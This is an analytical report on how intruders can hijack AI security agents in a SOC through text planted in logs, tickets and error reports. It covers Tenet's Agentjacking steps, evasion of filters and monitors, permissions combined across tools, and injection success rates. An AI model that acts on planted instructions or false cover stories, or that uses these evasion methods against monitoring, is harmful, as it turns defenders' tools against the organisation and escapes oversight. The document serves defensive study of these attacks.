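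An agent that its owner calls read-only may be able to do more than read. Park describes a widely used package that connects agents to PostgreSQL databases and is advertised as read-only. A way around that restriction had been public for more than a year, but the package still had the flaw, and users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times. A person is unlikely to enter the right sequence of commands by accident, but an agent may issue it because a support ticket describes it. Park's company reported the flaw in January 2026, and the package disappeared from Docker Hub, the site that distributed it, shortly afterwards. Park also notes that database roles usually control which tables an agent can read but not which rows, so an agent that legitimately reads one customer's record may be able to read everyone's. Read-only access of this kind won't let an intruder isolate a server, but it may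 expose secrets if the agent can also post them somewhere.

Timing also limits the attacker, because in the Cloudflare and Datadog attacks nothing happens until a member of staff asks the agent to look. An intruder who wants a firewall rule changed at two in the morning can't count on that. This limit comes from how people use Cursor and Claude Code and doesn't apply to every agent. A security agent that investigates each new alert automatically needs no request, and the alert itself may start it. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* reports that at the 2025 Black Hat conference, the company Zenity demonstrated hijacks of workplace agents that required no user interaction. Those were general business agents, but the demonstrations suggest that only some products need a request. The more a SOC automates its first look at alerts, the more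 control an intruder has over when the agent reads the planted text.

The premise about what tools check is accurate for most current tools, because a request normally arrives without the material that led the model to make it. Business News This Week's *When Data Becomes Instructions*, a column from the security company Check Point, notes that a tool call is visible but the context behind it may be spread over half a dozen systems. To refuse a request because of its origin, a console would need a trustworthy record of that context.

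A tool can block a request without knowing where it came from. An organisation can deny DNS changes to every agent, or require a second administrator to approve them no matter who makes the request. Mandiant recommended approvals for device-management changes with stolen human accounts in mind, but those approvals would stop a hijacked agent just as well. These rules cover the action itself, so they still apply to an attacker who never signs in.

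### When an analyst takes the agent's advice

An intruder may still benefit from hijacking an agent that can only make recommendations. Suppose the intruder controls a web server and has run a suspicious program on it, which raises an alert. They have also planted log text that describes the program as a backup tool that the EDR software keeps interrupting. The agent reads the log, describes the alert as a false alarm and recommends that the EDR software ignore the program's folder. An analyst finds the recommendation plausible and makes the change in the console.

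The analyst signs in with their own password and second factor, on their own laptop, from their usual desk. Every check passes because the person really is the analyst. The analyst then makes a change that the agent never had the authority to make, and the intruder gains a folder that the EDR software ignores without signing in to any security tool.

The confused deputy in this case is the analyst, who unknowingly uses their own authority for somebody else's purpose. The agent's role is closer to supplying false evidence. If the agent had held the permission and the analyst had only approved its request, the agent would be the deputy and the analyst would be a failed safeguard. Reducing the agent's permissions therefore wouldn't help the SOC in this example, because the agent has none. Limiting who can add exclusions, or requiring a second person to agree, would help.

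Unlike Hardy's compiler, an analyst can find out where the idea came from. Someone who opened the raw log would probably be suspicious of an entry containing such a long explanation. The agent's summary may remove that clue, because it puts the intruder's claim into the same neutral prose as the genuine findings. Hebenstreit advises people to review the alerts and logs without running them through a language model. This is sensible for important decisions, but a SOC that did it for every alert would give up most of the labour savings the agent was meant to provide.

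The closest we have to a test of this example is the Sentry attack, in which Seer recommended a fix and Cursor carried it out. Cursor was the deputy because it had the power to run commands. Since Cursor is a program, the attack doesn't show how often a human analyst would accept planted advice. An analyst might be more sceptical, or might accept the advice because they are tired and have many alerts left to read.

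An intruder can also deceive analysts without an agent, for example by phoning them. But a call requires a convincing caller, and the analyst may remember the conversation. Planted text takes less effort and can reach a SOC where the intruder doesn't know anybody's name. Unlike planted text, though, a caller can answer questions and change their story.

### Which intruders need a way around the login

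Not needing a login matters most to an intruder with no access to the organisation. Every other route to response permissions requires them to obtain an account or token and use it unnoticed. The Cloudflare attack needed one blocked web request. According to Infosecurity Magazine, successful attackers can also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, which would let them return without an account that the SOC could disable. But an outsider gains this only if the agent both reads outside text and can act on it. If the agent only makes recommendations, the attacker depends on an analyst making a mistake, and phishing the analyst may work better.

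Controlling one host doesn't give an intruder a login to the EDR console, but the security agent may already have one. The intruder is also better placed than an outsider to put text where the agent will read it. How much they need the agent depends on what the host contains. If it is an analyst's workstation with an open console session, they can use that session without the agent's help, and most device and location checks will pass because the activity comes from the same computer and address.

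An intruder already signed in to an analyst's account gains little from avoiding a login. Someone who has bought a password or token but hasn't used it could gain more, if they expect the first sign-in to raise an alert. They might prefer to try hijacking the agent with planted text first and keep the account in reserve, as long as a failed attempt wouldn't prompt the SOC to reset everybody's sessions.

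An intruder who has the agent's own credential can log in with it unless the tools accept it only from the agent's server. Even then, breaking into that server would work as well as hijacking the agent.

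## Actions that look like routine automation

A SOC also watches what accounts do after they sign in, so an intruder who avoids the login can still be caught. Some argue that hijacking an agent helps here too, because the agent works under its normal identity, from its normal server, with tools it uses every day. If it isolates machines all week, monitoring software has nothing unusual to flag when it isolates one more. Someone with a stolen analyst account has to imitate a person whose habits they may not know.

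### Whose name is in the log

When someone isolates a machine, the EDR console records which account gave the command. If the agent has a service identity, meaning its own account, the log shows the agent's name. If it has a delegated identity, it acts with an analyst's permission and presents a token derived from the analyst's, so the log usually shows the analyst's name. To anyone who reads that entry later, the action looks like one the analyst could have taken by hand.

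Microsoft has tried to make the difference visible in Entra Agent ID, the part of its identity platform that gives agents their own accounts. Entra's audit log records changes to accounts and applications, and its entries can name both the identity that initiated a change and the one that performed it. Microsoft has added a property to these fields that marks an identity as an agent and gives its type. The types include an agent's own account and a user account that belongs to an agent and lets it act with a user's delegated permissions. An investigator can therefore search for changes that involved an agent.

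This only works for agents that the organisation has registered as agents. Entra labels ordinary applications and service accounts "notAgentic", so an agent connected through an old service account would presumably look like any other program. A rule for the agent's own identity also doesn't cover delegated access, because in that case Entra's sign-in rules check the user the agent is acting for.

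Sign-ins are harder to follow than changes. Entra separates sign-ins into four logs, two for software and two for users (interactive, where the person takes part, and non-interactive). Microsoft says an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of them, depending on its permissions. According to Microsoft, the classic view includes only interactive sign-ins. Agent identities can't use Entra's sign-in pages, so a SOC that relies on the classic view would miss an agent's own sign-ins.

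Even a perfect log of this kind would name only the account, not whoever wrote the text the agent had read.

Many organisations don't have logs this clear. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January. Its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% could not clearly tell AI agents' actions from those of humans. That figure may overstate the problem, because Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes it as the share who can't "very clearly" tell the two apart, which may include some who manage fairly well. The identity company Aembit, which sells a product for this problem, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

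The answers about accounts are more useful, since they concern a fact and not a feeling of confidence. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives them in full:

| How the organisation identifies its agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for each agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
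| Not sure | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods, and they cover agents of every kind. Half of the respondents' organisations run security or monitoring agents, and a SOC may well keep better track of those than of a sales chatbot. Still, an intruder is hardest to spot where an agent uses a shared account, because the log doesn't show whether the agent, a script or a colleague gave the command.

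### A server isolated at 03:00

Suppose a company's SOC has one analyst on duty overnight. At 03:00 someone or something isolates the server that collects logs from the company's factory, and the SIEM stops receiving those logs. An intruder might want this to hide what they do next.

In one version, the intruder has bought a session token belonging to Dana, an analyst who works days. The intruder opens the EDR console from their own computer, finds the server and isolates it. In the other, the intruder controls a laptop at the factory and has planted log entries that describe the server as the source of an attack. The security agent, which has its own service identity, reads those entries while investigating an alert and isolates the server.

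| Signal | Tool or person that could notice it | Stolen analyst account | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Identity platform | Dana's session appears at a new address and on a new device | Agent connects from its usual server |
| Isolation command | EDR console | Dana's name, outside her working hours | Agent's name, and agents work at all hours |
| Activity beforehand | EDR console | Someone browses the list of machines | Agent makes its usual queries about an alert |
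| Written reason | Case-management system | None, unless the intruder writes one | Agent writes one |
| Planted text | SIEM or the original log | None | Present, if somebody reads the raw entries |
| Missing factory logs | SIEM, if it has a rule for silent sources | Yes | Yes |
| Lost connection | Factory staff | Yes | Yes |

The identity platform could flag a stolen token before the intruder reaches the server, but a hijacked agent would give that platform nothing to flag. Whether the intruder or the agent isolates the server, the EDR console records the isolation as a command that the account had permission to give.

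The night analyst can settle the first case by phoning Dana, who will say she was asleep. With the agent, there is nobody to phone, and its case note gives a plausible reason for the isolation because the agent took that reason from the planted text. A record of the agent's prompts and tool calls would show where the reason came from, if the SOC keeps one and the analyst thinks to check it.

A careful intruder can remove some of the signals in the first case by waiting until Dana is at work or by acting from her workstation. Dana could still say that she hadn't isolated anything, but somebody would have to ask her.

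The comparison also changes if the agent uses access delegated by Dana. The log then shows her name at 03:00, she denies the activity, and the SOC reasonably concludes that somebody has stolen her account. Staff revoke her sessions and reset her password. This may cut off the agent too, but the planted text stays in the log, and the agent could read it again as soon as Dana reconnects it. A hijack through delegated access is therefore more likely to raise suspicion, but staff suspect a stolen account rather than the agent.

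### Agentjacking

Tenet Security, the company behind Ghostjacking, has made a stronger claim than the example supports. Its June 2026 study, *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, describes an attack Tenet calls Agentjacking as "invisible to every security control".

The attack targets programming agents connected to Sentry, the error-reporting service, and works as follows:

1. The attacker copies a company's Sentry identifier from the public code of its website.
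2. They use it to submit a false error report. Part of the report imitates Sentry's own advice on fixing errors and directs the reader to run a software package the attacker controls.
3. A developer asks their agent to deal with open Sentry issues, and the agent fetches the report.
4. The agent runs the package on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges.

Tenet tried this with its own package and succeeded 85% of the time across popular programming agents including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that the attack worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, and that agents at more than 100 organisations, including a Fortune 100 technology company, ran the package. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that instructing agents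 to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack.

The 85% is presumably how often agents in Tenet's controlled tests ran the package after reading the report. It can't be a share of the 2,388 organisations where Tenet found exposed identifiers, because 100 organisations would be only about 4% of them. The 4% isn't a failure rate, since many of the 2,388 may never have connected an agent to Sentry.

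Tenet argues that the attack is invisible because every step is authorised. Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has the public identifier, the developer has connected the agent to Sentry, and the agent is allowed to run packages. A control that only checks whether each action is permitted will therefore let the whole attack through. The tests support this much, which matters because companies rely heavily on permission checks. The Next Web lists EDR, firewalls, VPNs and identity controls among the defences the attack gets past.

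As with Ghostjacking, a SOC can still set alerts on permitted actions, and the study is weaker evidence about such alerts. Tenet's package only had to prove that the agent would run it. A thief's package would also have to collect passwords or keys and send them somewhere, and either step might raise an alert. Hackread reports the claim more cautiously, saying such tools "may struggle" to catch the attack.

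An outside tester also can't easily know what a company noticed. The tester learns that the package ran, but normally wouldn't learn that an alert appeared in the company's SOC an hour later or that an analyst closed it. Tenet could check for alerts on its own test machines, but that would show only how its own tools behaved with its own settings.

Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", meaning while the agent is working, which is where Tenet's own product operates. But the false report also stays in Sentry, where a person or program can inspect it. Sentry responded to Tenet by filtering out the particular text used in the test. The filter is a weak defence because an attacker could reword the report, but it does show that the attack contained text that Sentry could detect.

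### Alerts that analysts have learned to close

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor's article in The Hacker News, analyses about 16.9 million SOC alerts. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) came from AI tools and agents, and the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Programming agents caused most of them. These agents open command shells, read stored credentials, create network tunnels and download packages for legitimate reasons, but the detection software can't distinguish this activity from the early stages of a break-in.

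EDR software detects programming agents doing the kind of thing Tenet's attack involves. The vendor classified 94.1% of the alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks (such as an agent running with its safeguards switched off) and 0.02% as real attacks, or about 15 of 73,000 alerts. An analyst who dismissed every such alert would rarely be dismissing an attack, and would soon learn to close them quickly.

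These figures can't rule out Tenet's claim, because they don't include attacks that raised no alert. They do suggest that a hijack could go unnoticed even when the software raises an alert, because a person may dismiss it after seeing the same alert from the same agent forty times that month. The result is much the same for the intruder, but better sorting of alerts could help the SOC catch these hijacks.

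### What a narrow repertoire gives away

Programming agents give attackers unusually good cover. A developer's agent may run almost any command on any day, so it's difficult to say what would be abnormal. It also tends to run under the developer's identity rather than its own. A security agent with its own identity is easier to monitor. It may have a dozen tools, use most of them in the same order for each alert, and change things in only two or three ways, so the SOC can count what it does.

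Suppose an agent isolated 600 laptops last year and no servers. An alert for any server isolation by the agent would never have gone off. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in *n* independent trials has a true rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 600 isolations, that is 3/600, or one in 200. If the agent's work stayed the same, the SOC could expect at most about three false alarms a year.

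If Dana isolated 20 machines last year, all of them laptops, the same rule gives 3/20, or 15%, so her first server isolation would be weak evidence of compromise. Analysts are also given the unusual cases, so their work is irregular by design. In the 03:00 example, the agent's choice of target could therefore be more suspicious than Dana's, even though her sign-in was more suspicious than the agent's.

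This reply to the camouflage argument is good, but it depends on how the SOC has set things up. The agent needs its own identity, which only 36% of the survey's respondents said their organisations provide. If three scripts and two administrators share the account, somebody has probably used it on servers before. The agent's work also has to stay fairly stable. A new model, a new connection or changed instructions can make last year's count a poor guide, and the alert will then produce a burst of false alarms just when staff are getting used to the new arrangement. Nobody seems to have published a test of such rules against a hijacked security agent, so their practical value is uncertain.

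An intruder can also ask the agent for something it does all the time. If the agent closes 300 alerts a day as harmless, a rule based on counts won't flag one more that concerns the intruder's own activity. An outsider would have to guess what is normal for a particular company's agent, but closing alerts is a safe guess. Someone with an analyst's account could look through the agent's past actions in the console.

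Closing an alert or telling the EDR software to ignore a folder doesn't inconvenience anybody, so an agent with permission to do either regularly can help an intruder stay hidden without giving anyone a reason to complain. Isolating a server or disabling an account is much harder to hide. Factory staff lose their connection, or an employee can't sign in and phones the help desk, whether or not the monitoring software flagged the command. At night that call could take hours to come, which may be long enough for an intruder who only needs the logs to stop for a while.

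When people notice the disruption, they may not suspect an attack. Agents make mistakes, and a SOC that has had to reconnect several machines after mistaken isolations could easily take this for another one. The on-duty analyst reverses the isolation, records it as a false positive and perhaps asks the vendor to adjust the agent. Finding a stranger in an analyst's account would have led the SOC to investigate.

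## Permissions that cross several tools

An intruder who gets an agent to isolate one server uses one permission in one tool, and a stolen analyst account could often do the same. A hijack could offer more if the agent can make changes in several tools that the company has divided among its staff, because the intruder could then combine actions that no single employee can.

### How an agent collects permissions

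In larger SOCs, analysts tend to specialise. One looks after email and another the cloud accounts, and they often have to hand over a case because it leaves their area. A phishing investigation can move from the email to the account whose password the recipient typed in, then to the laptop where they opened the attachment, then to the address the laptop contacted. An agent that handles the whole case has to read from the mail system, the identity platform, the EDR console and the firewall. If it also finishes the response, it needs permission to change things in all four. Each connection is easy to justify, since avoiding handovers is much of the reason for buying the agent.

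Security teams may never review an agent's combined permissions. In *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, a column for the security publisher SecureWorld, Patel (2025) writes that pilot projects tend to give agents broad, catch-all roles, sometimes with write access "just for testing", and that six months later the agent's account still has those roles and the SOC depends on it.

The column opens with a story in which a large financial firm's AI analyst queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation while trying to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that access, and an audit later found it. Patel names neither the firm nor a source, so the story is unverified and useful only as an illustration. It involves no attacker, but if something like it happened, anyone who hijacked that agent could have reached payroll records that the SOC didn't know the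 agent could read.

### One pair against ten

Suppose a SOC has three analysts with two tools each, and an agent with five. (Dana is the analyst from the 03:00 example.)

| | Tools they can make changes in | Pairs of tools they can combine |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | EDR, ticketing | 1 |
| Marek | Firewall, email | 1 |
| Ruth | Identity platform, cloud | 1 |
| Security agent | EDR, firewall, email, identity platform, cloud | 10 |

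Someone with *n* tools can combine them in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two tools and 10 for five. Marek and Ruth can each make one of the agent's ten pairs, and nobody on the team can make any of the other eight alone.

One of the eight is EDR with the firewall. Suppose an intruder controls a laptop in the finance department and wants to run a program that collects files and sends them to an outside server. The EDR software would stop the program, and the firewall would block the server's address. Dana's account would let the intruder tell the EDR software to ignore the program, and Marek's would let them unblock the address. They would need to steal both accounts, and each theft is a separate chance of getting caught. A hijacked agent could make both changes, perhaps after being given one false story that the program is new backup software and the address is where it stores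 its copies.

The split in access between Dana and Marek works as a safeguard, though the company may never have meant it as one. Connecting the agent to both tools removes that safeguard.

Counting pairs is a crude measure, though, because most pairs do no particular harm and some tools are more powerful than others. If Ruth's role on the identity platform lets her assign roles to other people, she may be able to make herself an administrator of the EDR console and the firewall too. Her account would then be worth more to an attacker than the agent. Scattered Spider used an Okta account in roughly this way.

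### What agents on the market can do

Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls and EDR software, sells a set of agents called Cortex AgentiX. Its *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* describes an IT agent that manages staff identities, contains threats on machines and networks, and handles software patches. Other agents in the set investigate and contain email attacks, collect evidence from machines and clean them up across the major EDR products, or audit firewalls and help tidy their rules. The IT agent does much the same work as the agent in the example.

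However, an AgentiX agent runs with the permissions of the person who invokes it. Every user can open every system agent, but a plan stops when it reaches an action that user couldn't take by hand. If Dana ran the example's agent under this rule, it could make changes only in the EDR console, the one tool they share, so it would have no pairs. Palo Alto Networks' *Architecting Autonomous SecOps* adds that isolating a host or deleting a firewall rule pauses until a person approves it.

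A hijack is still useful to an attacker under this rule, though more limited. An intruder who plants text in a log can't choose who will ask the agent about it, but doesn't need that person's account either. If the SOC manager holds every role and investigates the alert, the agent works with the manager's permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *AI is making adversaries 100x faster*, a product page, also advertises agents that customers can trigger autonomously. When nobody invokes the agent, somebody presumably has to decide in advance whose permissions it uses, and a broad account would be the convenient choice.

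Microsoft offers a much narrower agent, the Phishing Triage Agent, which starts automatically when an employee reports a suspicious email. It can read emails and basic security data and manage alerts. It closes reports that it judges to be false alarms and leaves real threats open for an analyst. Its required permissions don't let it isolate a machine, disable an account or block an address, so a successful hijack would do little more than get a malicious email dismissed, though that could be all a phishing attacker wants.

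Even this agent can end up with more access than it needs. Microsoft recommends giving it a new identity, but customers can connect an existing user account instead, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises using a dedicated account with minimal permissions. An administrator who connects their own account would give the agent broad access, at least as far as its tools allow.

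Google's Triage and Investigation agent mostly reads data. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists built-in tools that search logs, look up known threats, explain commands in plain language and reconstruct the sequence of programs behind an alert. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, the agent also supports closing alerts and starting remediation, while analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps* (2026) reports that a separate Google agent writes new detection rules and installs them automatically.

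All of this comes from the vendors, who describe how their products should behave, not how they behave under attack. If their descriptions are accurate, none of the three has built an agent like the one in the example, which has standing authority over five tools and needs no one's approval to act. A company is more likely to create that agent itself by connecting a model to its tools through a service account. Patel says most SOC agents are built this way, with one or more service accounts that have "real permissions".

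### Reading in one tool and writing in another

Combined permissions can also do harm when one of them is read-only. For example, Mandiant's testers talked an internal assistant into copying private code to their own GitHub account. According to Help Net Security's coverage of Mandiant's September 2026 report, the assistant managed the company's code repositories and the pipelines that build and release its software, so it had a legitimate reason to read private code. Its permitted connection to GitHub was also ordinary, since many companies keep code there.

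The case shows how harmless permissions can combine, but not that the assistant could reach further than a person. A developer at the same company could probably read the same code and connect to the same site, so a stolen developer account might have worked just as well. The assistant also wasn't a security agent, and the testers could apparently hold a conversation with it.

An intruder who can talk to an agent can more easily find useful combinations of permissions. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026, the earlier edition from March) describes testers asking an agent for a detailed list of its tools and internal capabilities, which can be enough to map what an attacker could do with it. Someone who plants text in a log from outside doesn't normally see the agent's answer, and would have to guess that it controls both the EDR software and the firewall.

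Mandiant also suggests looking for "illogical chains of tool use", such as an agent that reads a database and immediately contacts an outside service. This is sensible because it examines the combination of actions rather than each one alone. It is harder to apply in a SOC, where isolating a machine and then changing the firewall is an ordinary response. A rule could look for an exclusion in the EDR software followed by an unblocked address, which is less common.

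### When one agent's output is another's input

A SOC might try to solve this by dividing the work among agents as it does among people. Suppose a triage agent reads raw logs and can change only the case notes. A response agent reads the notes and can isolate machines and change the firewall, but never sees the logs. Each agent looks safe when a reviewer considers it separately.

Planted text can lead the triage agent to record in the case notes that a server is attacking the rest of the network. The response agent then reads this as a trusted finding, with no sign that an intruder supplied it. The intruder can now exploit the permissions of the triage agent and of every agent that acts on its notes. Similarly, in Ghostjacking's Sentry chain, Seer's analysis led Cursor to run the attacker's fix.

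Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, as reported in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), describes a hypothetical example of the same pattern, in which a compromised research agent hides instructions in its output and a financial agent follows them, making unintended trades. The evidence for chains of security agents in particular is thin and comes from laboratory tests on programming tools.

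The products are nevertheless moving in that direction. CrowdStrike sells an orchestration layer that combines its own agents with those built by customers and other companies. Agents in such a system may also read each other's work long after a case has closed. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* summarises a survey of agents in IT operations, which warns that attackers could corrupt the runbooks and incident histories an agent consults so that it reaches the conclusions they want. If a triage agent writes a false explanation into a case in March, another agent could treat it as precedent in June.

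Chaining agents also makes things harder for the intruder, because the triage agent summarises what it reads and may leave out the address or file name that the intruder needed the response agent to act on. If the agents all ran with the same analyst's permissions, as Palo Alto's rule would require for agents that one person invokes, passing work between them would not let them do anything that analyst couldn't.

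### What already crosses tools

Single sign-on saves an intruder from stealing several passwords, but it doesn't give the stolen account any new roles, so it doesn't by itself give the intruder the agent's reach. An analyst's login may open the firewall's management page and still not allow changes to a rule. Single sign-on matters more when the stolen account already has broad roles or can assign them.

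Older automation platforms are a stronger comparison. A SOAR platform connects to EDR, email and firewalls because its playbooks need them, and the new agents grow out of these platforms. Palo Alto calls AgentiX the next generation of its Cortex XSOAR, and CrowdStrike has combined its Falcon Fusion SOAR with its AI products. Unlike a playbook, an agent chooses which actions to combine. If a company has a playbook that isolates a machine and blocks an address, an intruder can trigger only that pair of actions, but could steer an agent connected to the same tools towards any of the ten pairs.

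An intruder who steals the account of someone who writes playbooks has all ten as well, and can run them directly without having to manipulate a model. Companies that use SOAR have had accounts this powerful for years. Many also have senior analysts who cover for everyone else and hold every role the agent has. In a SOC with two staff, both probably do.

After customers set up the Phishing Triage Agent, Microsoft advises them to make sure that the group monitoring it has equal or higher permissions. If a SOC applied this to the five-tool agent, at least one person would have access to all five tools, so the agent could never have more access than the SOC's most privileged account.

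The intruder, though, can't always get the best account. A caller who tricks the help desk gets whichever employee's login the help desk will reset, and a buyer on a criminal forum gets what is for sale. The useful comparison is between the agent and the account the intruder could obtain, counting only the permissions the agent has and the account lacks. The agent adds EDR, firewall and email access when compared with Ruth's account without the power to assign roles, but it may add nothing when compared with the SOC manager's.

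An agent's permissions across several tools give an intruder a reason to hijack it even when they are already inside an analyst's account. Avoiding a login is worth little to them at that point, but the agent may have access that the account lacks. Suppose the account belongs to Dana, who can write tickets but cannot change the firewall. If the agent reads tickets and has its own credential, a false ticket might get the firewall changed. If the agent instead runs with the permissions of whoever invokes it, invoking it as Dana gains the intruder nothing, and they have to wait for a colleague with more permissions to run it on the ticket.

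Hijacking an agent is likely to offer the largest advantage at companies that carefully limit their staff's permissions. Many of these companies grant powerful roles only for a limited time, through services such as Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management. Microsoft says the Phishing Triage Agent can't use that service when it runs under a user account, because the service doesn't support work that runs continuously in the background. That agent has few permissions, but a broader agent on the same kind of account would face the same constraint. The SOC manager might hold the firewall role for an hour on a Tuesday afternoon, while the agent has it all week. An intruder who stole the manager's account on Sunday night would first have to request the role, which may mean passing another identity check.

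## How reliably an intruder can steer a security agent

A hijacked agent is useful to an intruder only if it does what they want, however many tools it can reach. An intruder logged in as an analyst can isolate a server directly from the EDR console and see within seconds whether it worked. If the console blocks the action, they can try another machine or look for an account with a different role.

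An intruder who plants text in a log usually can't see the SOC's instructions to the model, the list of tools or the agent's case note. If nothing happens, the logging system may have dropped the text, or the agent may never have read the entry. The model may also have ignored it, or reported it to an analyst who is now looking for whoever wrote it. The intruder can see some results from outside, such as a website's traffic arriving at their server. But if they wanted an alert closed, they will notice only that nobody comes to investigate, which would also happen if the SOC were quietly watching them.

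### The steps between a log entry and an action

In the 03:00 example, the intruder wanted the agent to isolate the server that collects the factory's logs. Five things have to happen:

1. The logging system keeps the planted text.
2. The agent reads that entry.
3. The model accepts what the text claims or asks for.
4. The model requests the right action on the right server.
5. The EDR console, and any approval gate, lets the request through.

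If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single unreliable step can lower that sharply. If the model accepts the text only 8% of the time and the other four steps stay at 90%, the chain works about 5% of the time.

Most published tests measure only what the model does with text that has already reached it, so their rates are not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Few tests cover the earlier steps. Seymour studied the first of them, but the poster's abstract gives no rates. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a prototype that reads alerts from Wazuh, an open-source security platform. A rule-based filter in front of the model stopped 3 of the 20 injections placed in raw log fields. The filter was built to catch known signatures and oddly structured entries, so it was unlikely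 to catch a plausible sentence.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested commercial filters on 32 poisoned log entries. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same text without the log formatting. An intruder can also split the text across several entries, so that a filter reading one entry at a time misses it. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that this worked 76.4% of the time. Filters are therefore a weak obstacle at present, although ordinary truncation might still cut the text short.

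### Getting a wrong verdict

The easiest way to steer an agent is to mislead its judgment, because that requires no tool call or permission. Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on three tasks, for 48 conditions with 120 malicious log entries each. Text that ordered GPT-4o mini to disregard its instructions never got it to label an attack benign. When the model had no defences, false claims of authority, such as a note that appeared to be from a SOC administrator, got it to label 68% of the attacks benign. When the task was to summarise the logs, text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official finding succeeded 96% of the time.

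These summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They hardly ever labelled it benign outright, so a monitor that only looks for explicit "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of the successes.

Defences cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But these averages include two kinds of text that almost never worked, which an intruder who had rehearsed wouldn't choose. The defence with the lowest average success rate limited the model to fixed answers, yet the most effective kind of text still worked against it 33% of the time on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on recommended responses. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time on an undefended model, but the real rate was zero, so results from one generation of models can be badly wrong for the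 next.

Tests on other models found a wide range of success rates. Karanjai and colleagues used a test set of 2,569 poisoned entries, and their attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models. With several layers of defence, 8.4% still got through. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which a poisoned network log targeted a SOC summariser built on one of five open models. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%). The two projects used different texts, models and definitions of success, so their results don't show that one group of models is five times safer than the other.

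The wording of the SOC's own request can matter as much as the model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima ran 800 trials of an attack meant to make a forensic agent hide a malicious scheduled task, with 50 runs for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request. When the request specified an exact output format, three of the models never hid the task and the fourth hid it in 12% of runs. When the analyst asked for a concise evaluation, the same attack text worked on Qwen3-235B in every run and on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 10% of runs. An intruder can't control how the analyst phrases the request and normally can't find out.

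### Cover stories

An intruder's crude orders now fail against most good models, and something closer to an ordinary lie works instead. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, and assigned language models to close false alarms. Fixed strings, such as instructions to classify the event as harmless, changed one verdict by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap Google model, and none by the larger Gemini 4.

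Canale then had another model write the planted text and use each verdict to try again. The texts that worked were false explanations with no instructions in them, for instance that a team of engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Telling the model that reads the logs to treat every field as data doesn't help against this, because a false explanation is data. A SOC also can't tell that model to disregard every claim about what happened, because finding out what happened is why it reads logs.

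*ALIBI* (2026) applies the same idea to malware analysis, using a file that describes itself coherently as a legitimate security component. The model follows its instructions and reasons coherently, but reaches the wrong conclusion. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 2026, Wilson altered one piece of evidence per trial and found that a single field could change a triage agent's verdict. The agent's written reasoning stayed coherent, so the wrong verdict looked well reasoned.

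False stories don't always succeed either. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that current defences mostly can't detect them, because those defences look for instructions. But it also cites a test by Thornton in which comments claiming the code had already been audited didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models, possibly because a model reviewing code can check the code itself. A model reading a log entry about an authorised repair may have nothing to check the entry against, unless the SOC connects the model to the ticket system.

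### Mistakes the agent makes anyway

Canale also measured how often the model closes real attacks when nobody is trying to deceive it, which injection studies often leave out. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks (41%) with no planted text. On the rest, the adaptive attacker succeeded 22% of the time with its first text and 56% within eight. In total, Flash-lite closed about 54% of the attacks after one text and 74% after eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 (14%) without planted text, and the attacker raised this to about 29%.

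The gain from planting text is the difference between those figures, about 13 percentage points for a single text against flash-lite. An intruder who plants no text has a fair chance of getting the same verdict and leaves nothing incriminating in the log. The simulated attacker also saw the verdict each time, which a real one usually wouldn't.

Closing one alert may not hide an attack. Canale's complete system sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts without asking a model, and it raised alerts on the different accounts and machines that an attack touched. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in that system and failed each time. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack, which it couldn't influence, stayed open. Seven cases are too few to call the design safe, and on three new simulated worlds the model hid four attacks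 from the analysts even though no one was manipulating it.

An intruder often needs the agent to reach several wrong verdicts. If an intrusion raises three alerts and the agent has an even chance of closing each one, the chance that it closes all three is one in eight, assuming the verdicts are independent. A single story that explains all three would be more likely to work, but the intruder would need to know which alerts their activity had raised.

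### Getting one action

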